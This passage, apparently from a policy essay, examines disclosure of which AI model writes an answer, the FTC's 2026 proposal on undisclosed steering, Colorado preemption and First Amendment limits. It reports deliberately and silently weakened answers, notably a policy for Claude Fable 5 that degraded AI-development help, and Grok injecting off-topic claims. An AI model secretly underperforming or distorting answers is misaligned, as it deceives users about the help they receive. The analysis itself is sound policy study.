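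Resellers are a harder problem because the model field in an API response is ordinary text, which a dishonest gateway can replace with any name. The law would have to require each company in the chain to pass the record on unchanged. Even then, customers would have to trust the first company's records unless it also supplied technical proof, such as attestation.

A notice could also help people evade safety filters, a risk Anthropic accepted when it made its filter on AI development visible. A company could reduce this risk by giving a broad reason, such as "safety restriction" or "account restriction", without revealing what triggered the restriction. The user would still know to treat the answer with more care.

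Some sellers would object to naming their supplier. A small firm may have spent months finding an inexpensive model that works well for its customers, and a competitor could copy the choice in a day. The law could exempt products that make no claim about their model and charge nothing extra for it, though this would leave out customers who care about privacy. Frequent tests of new versions would also add many dates to the record that are meaningless to most people. In the United States, constitutional limits on compelled speech would restrict what the law could require.

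### Whether people would use it

No published study appears to have tested a notice like this. The best evidence comes from other kinds of labels and from how people use model menus, and much of it is discouraging. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked visitors to 90 online software sellers and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement. People would probably open a separate page naming the model no more often.

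Most ChatGPT users also paid little attention to which model they used when they could choose. Sam Altman wrote in August 2025 that before GPT-5's router arrived, only 7% of Plus subscribers used a reasoning model on a given day, although their plan included several. The share rose to 24% once the router began choosing for them. Many of these users would presumably ignore a model's name in small print.

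Research on web browsers suggests that people don't notice when a sign of security disappears. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) removed the signs of a secure connection from a bank's login page, and every participant still entered their password. Users would probably also fail to notice if a chatbot merely stopped showing the word "Pro".

Warnings that interrupt people can work much better, though not always. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, studied more than 25 million browser warnings. Google Chrome users clicked past only about a quarter of its full-page warnings about malware and fake websites, but 70% of its warnings about faulty security certificates.

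Too many notices can cause the same problem. The Commission's guidelines warn of "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing messages they see constantly. This is a good reason to keep the ordinary label small and save the prominent message for a switch to a weaker model. If a product switches so often that the messages become annoying, the company should probably change how it describes the product to buyers.

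A label can also influence companies even when few customers read it. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects* (Shangguan et al., 2019) combined 60 studies of food labels. Labels reduced the calories people consumed by about 7%, while manufacturers cut the trans fat in labelled products by about 64%. An AI company that had to display "Mini" above answers on a $200 plan might likewise switch to that model less often, and a few attentive users could publicise a pattern.

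Food makers knew that laboratories could check what was in their products, but it is harder to check which model wrote a chatbot's answer. A chatbot company could test a notice about model switches by showing it to a random half of its subscribers, then counting how many retried a question, waited for the stronger model or cancelled. A company that was switching models without telling customers would have good reason not to run this experiment, because the results would show how much the model's identity matters to them.

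## The FTC's 2026 proposal on undisclosed steering and the limits on required disclosure

A company can correctly name the model behind every answer and still design that model to pursue aims it doesn't disclose to users. On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on such aims. The agency argued that hiding them can be deceptive under Section 5 of the FTC Act, and that Section 5 therefore overrides state laws that would require the deception.

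The FTC drafted its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) at the White House's request. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025, directed the FTC to address state laws that make companies alter the "truthful outputs of AI models". Both commissioners voted for the draft (FTC, 2026), and the public had until July 31 to comment. At the end of August, the Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed the statement as a proposal with no effective date. No final version appears to have followed by early December.

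### The promise the FTC finds in AI advertising

According to the draft, AI companies have told customers, expressly or by implication, that their systems aim for "the best output possible given technological and resource constraints". The FTC cites marketing and blog posts from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, including Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". Because of such claims, customers reasonably expect a system to try to answer accurately. A company that secretly designs it to put another goal first has misled them about something that affects their decisions.

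The FTC's main example is a developer that trains a model to distort answers to factual questions in order to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices". The developer's reasons would make no difference, whether it was trying to make money, influence public opinion or obey a state law.

The policy makes an exception for ordinary hallucinations. If a model invents a court case because of its technical limits, the company has not broken a promise that the model will give the best answer it can. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the company could still violate Section 5 by misstating how often this happens. Users can rarely tell why an answer is wrong, so an investigator would need the company's training instructions and internal messages to know whether the exception applied.

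A company could keep its other goals if it disclosed them clearly. The FTC would not accept a sentence in the terms of service, or a single notice that later advertising obscures. The further a system departs from what users expect, the more "persistent and prominent" the notice must be. The draft suggests no wording, and Arnold & Porter asks whether a company could simply say that it designs its system to comply with the law, including anti-discrimination law.

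The FTC's draft is a policy statement, which does not bind a court, so in a contested case the agency would still have to prove what customers understood. Stanford Law School's *When (or How) Principles Can Become Law* (2026) gives the draft too much weight when it predicts that companies would bear the burden of rebutting the expectation the FTC describes.

### An implied claim without a survey

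Sayyed, who directed the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021, agrees that hidden objectives can deceive people and supports the draft's positions on motive, hallucinations and fine print. Sayyed mainly objects that the FTC treats slogans from several companies as one implied promise by the whole industry. Under its own 1983 statement, the FTC should examine each company's advertising and, where the meaning isn't clear, produce evidence of how customers understood it. The FTC also concedes in the draft that AI systems often pursue several objectives at once and that customers may expect this, but it does not explain which objectives would surprise customers.

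The FTC's evidence about customers is thin. The agency states that they accept AI answers without further checking more than 90% of the time. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, trace this claim to a report that 8.7% of users checked important facts in their conversations with Claude. The other users may have been busy or may not have cared much about the answer. The figure presumably also misses anyone who checked an answer elsewhere, and it doesn't measure whether users thought the model was neutral.

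The evidence that companies secretly train models to distort facts is also weak. Sayyed points out that it consists of one news story about an Anthropic employee's remarks. The FTC would not let an advertiser rely on so little evidence. Sayyed suggests that the agency first use its power to demand reports from companies to find out what they promise and whether the steering happens. The FTC could also use the reports to learn how often companies answer with a model other than the one requested.

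Sayyed also objects to a footnote that exempts steering through cybersecurity limits and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment does not protect. These exemptions may be sensible, but an undisclosed safety limit can steer a user away from a goal as much as an undisclosed political one can. Sayyed wants the FTC to treat both alike unless it has evidence that customers expect one and not the other.

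Unlike a distorted answer, an ordinary refusal is visible to the user, who can then try another service. The FTC could have exempted every limit that users can see and required disclosure of the rest. Instead, it exempted limits according to their purpose, which allows some to remain hidden.

### Who decides what is accurate

Three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), want the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They argue in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) that it would make the agency a judge of truth. Under the same policy, they say, a newspaper that put an ideology ahead of accuracy would have to change its editorial practices or carry a disclaimer that satisfied the government.

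The groups also explain why "accuracy" is hard to define for a chatbot. A diagnostic AI tool can be scored against known diagnoses, but a chatbot gives many kinds of answers, often to questions with no single correct one. To make a chatbot useful, its developer must also refine it after the initial training, often using people's judgments of which answers are better. An investigator therefore has no neutral original version against which to measure the steering.

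Szóka and colleagues add that the FTC has avoided such judgments before. In 2004, its chairman declined to act against the Fox News slogan "Fair and Balanced" because the agency would have had to evaluate the news itself. They conclude that the FTC cannot police claims of accuracy without judging accuracy itself. This is true of contested political questions, but not in general. The FTC had no such difficulty challenging Workado's claim of 98% accuracy, because whether a person or a machine wrote each test document is a matter of fact.

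A case that Szóka and colleagues discuss shows where the line might lie. In *FTC v. Agora Financial* (2020), a federal court in Maryland declined to judge whether a book's diabetes advice was medically sound. But it found that two claims in the book's advertising could be deceptive: that the plan had nothing to do with changing the reader's diet, although part of it did, and that the plan was scientifically proven. A claim about which model wrote an answer is like the diet claim, because an investigator can check it without deciding whether the advice is good.

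The three groups doubt that the FTC would apply its policy evenly. They cite xAI's chatbot Grok, which after an update repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about other subjects. According to the groups, neither the FTC nor the rest of the administration has taken any action against xAI.

Other comments partly support the FTC. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security think tank, argues in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that because people use AI for financial, legal and medical help, the integrity of these systems "becomes a consumer protection issue". In *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”* (2026), the R Street Institute shares the agency's concern about a patchwork of state laws but opposes federal policing of model outputs. The Cato Institute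 credits the draft with exposing free speech problems in state laws and urges the FTC to use Section 5 with restraint.

The FTC's best argument is that customers can't see a model's training instructions. Szóka and colleagues reply that people can compare several chatbots and leave one they consider biased. Comparing chatbots may work for an obvious political slant, but it works less well for a subtle distortion on a subject the user knows little about, which is when people most need help. Even Szóka and colleagues accept that a chatbot may deceive users if it recommends a product because of a hidden payment.

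### Colorado's law and federal override

Under the principle of preemption, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. The FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law, but the FTC argues in its draft that a state law requiring an AI company to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with Section 5. Its main example is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act.

xAI challenged the original act in court in April 2026 and the Justice Department joined the case, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). A federal judge ordered the state not to enforce the act for the time being, and the legislature replaced it in May. The new version takes effect on January 1, 2027. The FTC thinks it still creates the same problem: a developer might distort accurate outputs to avoid liability for unequal results among protected groups, such as races,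 without telling its customers.

Colorado's new law does not fit that theory well. As Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF describe it, the law covers tools that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans, and excludes systems not intended for such uses. The FTC's example involves a question about history, and a general chatbot's answer to such a question would normally fall outside the law. The law also does not require anyone to hide anything. Sayyed argues that a company could adjust its system to satisfy Colorado and disclose the adjustment to satisfy the FTC.

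The ACLU (2026) adds that people may reasonably expect an AI hiring tool to comply with discrimination law. Correcting a discriminatory tool can also make it more accurate. The ACLU cites a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended men over women because the men looked for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified.

The FTC could also argue that a state law is preempted because it obstructs the purpose of a federal one, even if a company could obey both. Arnold & Porter suggests the FTC might claim that laws like Colorado's pressure developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully. A court would decide the preemption question for itself. The only case the draft cites on preemption, *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline* (1988), involved a federal law that gave an agency comprehensive control over interstate gas rates and facilities, whereas Section 5 gives the FTC no comparable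 control over AI.

Courts have also refused to treat policy statements as a source of agency power. In 2010, a federal appeals court threw out a Federal Communications Commission order against the internet provider Comcast because the agency was trying to enforce principles from a policy statement. The FTC's theory would pose little threat to a state law that required companies to name the model they serve, because such a law would give customers more accurate information.

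### Would the proposal reach a secretly weakened model?

Anthropic's first policy for Claude Fable 5 is a good test of the proposal. The policy would have weakened some answers about AI development without telling the user, so someone who asked for the model's best help would have got less by design. This fits the FTC's theory even though Anthropic's purpose was not ideological, because motive is irrelevant under the draft. The disclosure in the system card would probably count as buried.

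Anthropic could argue that the policy was immaterial to nearly everyone because the company expected it to affect only a tiny share of traffic. The FTC could answer that AI developers were a distinct group of customers who had good reason to care about it.

The cybersecurity exemption would probably not protect Anthropic, because the company's stated worries about rivals and foreign adversaries were not about cybersecurity in the ordinary sense. A hidden limit on answers about hacking might be exempt, but the results would be hard to justify to a security researcher, since a weakened answer could mislead them just as badly as it could mislead an AI developer.

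| What the company does without telling users | Would the proposal reach it? |
|---|---|
| Trains a model to distort historical facts | Yes |
| Weakens answers about AI development | Probably |
| Weakens answers about hacking | Probably not, because of the exemption |
| Uses a smaller model when demand is high | Unclear |
| Gives a wrong answer because of technical limits | No |

It is unclear whether a company would break the implied promise by switching to a smaller model at busy times, because the promise allows for "resource constraints". The company could say that it gave the best answer it could with the computing power available. The FTC could reply that the customer had paid for a particular model, but that would be an ordinary case about a false claim of which model was used, and the agency could bring it without the new policy.

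### A narrower rule about the served model

Sayyed recommends limiting the policy to facts that investigators can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it named. A ban on naming one model when another wrote the answer would meet that standard. Investigators could use the company's logs to check which model wrote the answer, without judging whether the answer was accurate or biased. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF also accept that a company may commit ordinary deception if it secretly builds a product to behave differently from how it advertises it.

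This rule would have missed the weakened answers from Fable 5, because Fable itself would have written them. To catch them, the rule would also have to cover restrictions that a company applies only to certain requests or accounts. Whether the software applied a restriction to a request is also a factual question. The rule should exclude choices that shape the model's answers for everyone, or investigators would again have to argue about what a neutral model looks like.

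If a developer trained a model to distort history for all users, the model would still comply with the narrower rule as long as its name was correct. The rule avoids the dispute over accuracy by excluding the conduct that most concerns the FTC.

### What the government can make a company disclose

The FTC can ban false model names with little constitutional difficulty because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. A law requiring every company to label its answers would face more resistance because it would compel speech even from companies that had not deceived anyone.

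The leading case on required disclosure is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require lawyers to disclose that possibility. Under *Zauderer*, the government can require a business to give "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

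The Court showed the limits of this rule in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), known as *NIFLA*. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them run by opponents of abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services that included abortion. The Court sided with the centres because the notice was not about their own services and abortion was a controversial subject.

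California had also required unlicensed centres to disclose that they had no medical licence. The Court rejected this notice too, even though it stated a plain fact about the centre itself. The state had not shown that the notice was needed, and in some places centres would have had to print it in as many as 13 languages, which could drown out their own message.

Two decisions by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., suggest how judges might separate facts from judgments. In 2014, the court upheld a rule that meat labels must state the country where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered. In 2015, it struck down a requirement that some companies say their products had not been found to be "conflict free" if the minerals in them might have financed armed groups in central Africa. The court objected that this would force a company to condemn itself publicly.

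Technology companies have since won similar arguments. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), another appeals court ruled against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The ACLU cites the decision as a warning to the FTC, because the law forced companies to express views on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics".

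xAI is using the First Amendment against AB 2013, California's law on training data. It sued the state in December 2025, arguing that the law would force it to speak and to give up trade secrets. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued. That was not a final ruling. Even if xAI eventually wins, the result might not apply to a model's name, which would tell a competitor much less than a description of the training data.

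### Why a name might survive when an "ideology" would not

A notice such as "This answer came from GPT-6 Sol, November 3 version" discloses a fact that the company already has in its records and that an investigator can check. "This system puts equity ahead of accuracy" is different because it requires the company to accept the government's description of a disputed choice. A developer who corrects for biased data may believe that the correction makes the answers more accurate. If the FTC required the second notice, that developer would have to criticise its own product in words it thought were false.

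Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF think that a law requiring companies to publish their system prompts might survive a legal challenge. A company could disclose this existing text without taking a position on anything. White House rules for government AI purchases already let vendors meet a disclosure requirement this way. The same reasoning applies more strongly to a model's name, which is shorter and reveals less about how the product works. The groups are more cautious about requiring benchmark scores, because many benchmarks do not reliably measure what they are supposed to.

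A law requiring disclosure of model names could still fail in court. If a shop's chatbot makes no claim about its model, the government could not easily argue that a label is needed to prevent deception. It would have to rely on a broader interest in informing buyers, as it did for meat labels, and not every court accepts such an interest as sufficient.

The label's contents could also be controversial even if they are accurate. "Kimi K2.5" and "developed in China" are both factual, but members of Congress have made the use of Chinese models a political issue. Courts have not settled whether "uncontroversial" means that nobody disputes the fact or that nobody argues about the subject. Requiring an explanation for each switch would carry a similar risk if the law dictated words such as "weakened for ideological reasons". A company should be free to describe the reason accurately in its own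 words.

A disclosure law would be easiest to defend if it applied only to companies that advertise a model by name or charge more for access to it. The required notice would then add a fact missing from a claim the company chose to make, as Ohio's rule did for the lawyer who advertised "no legal fees".
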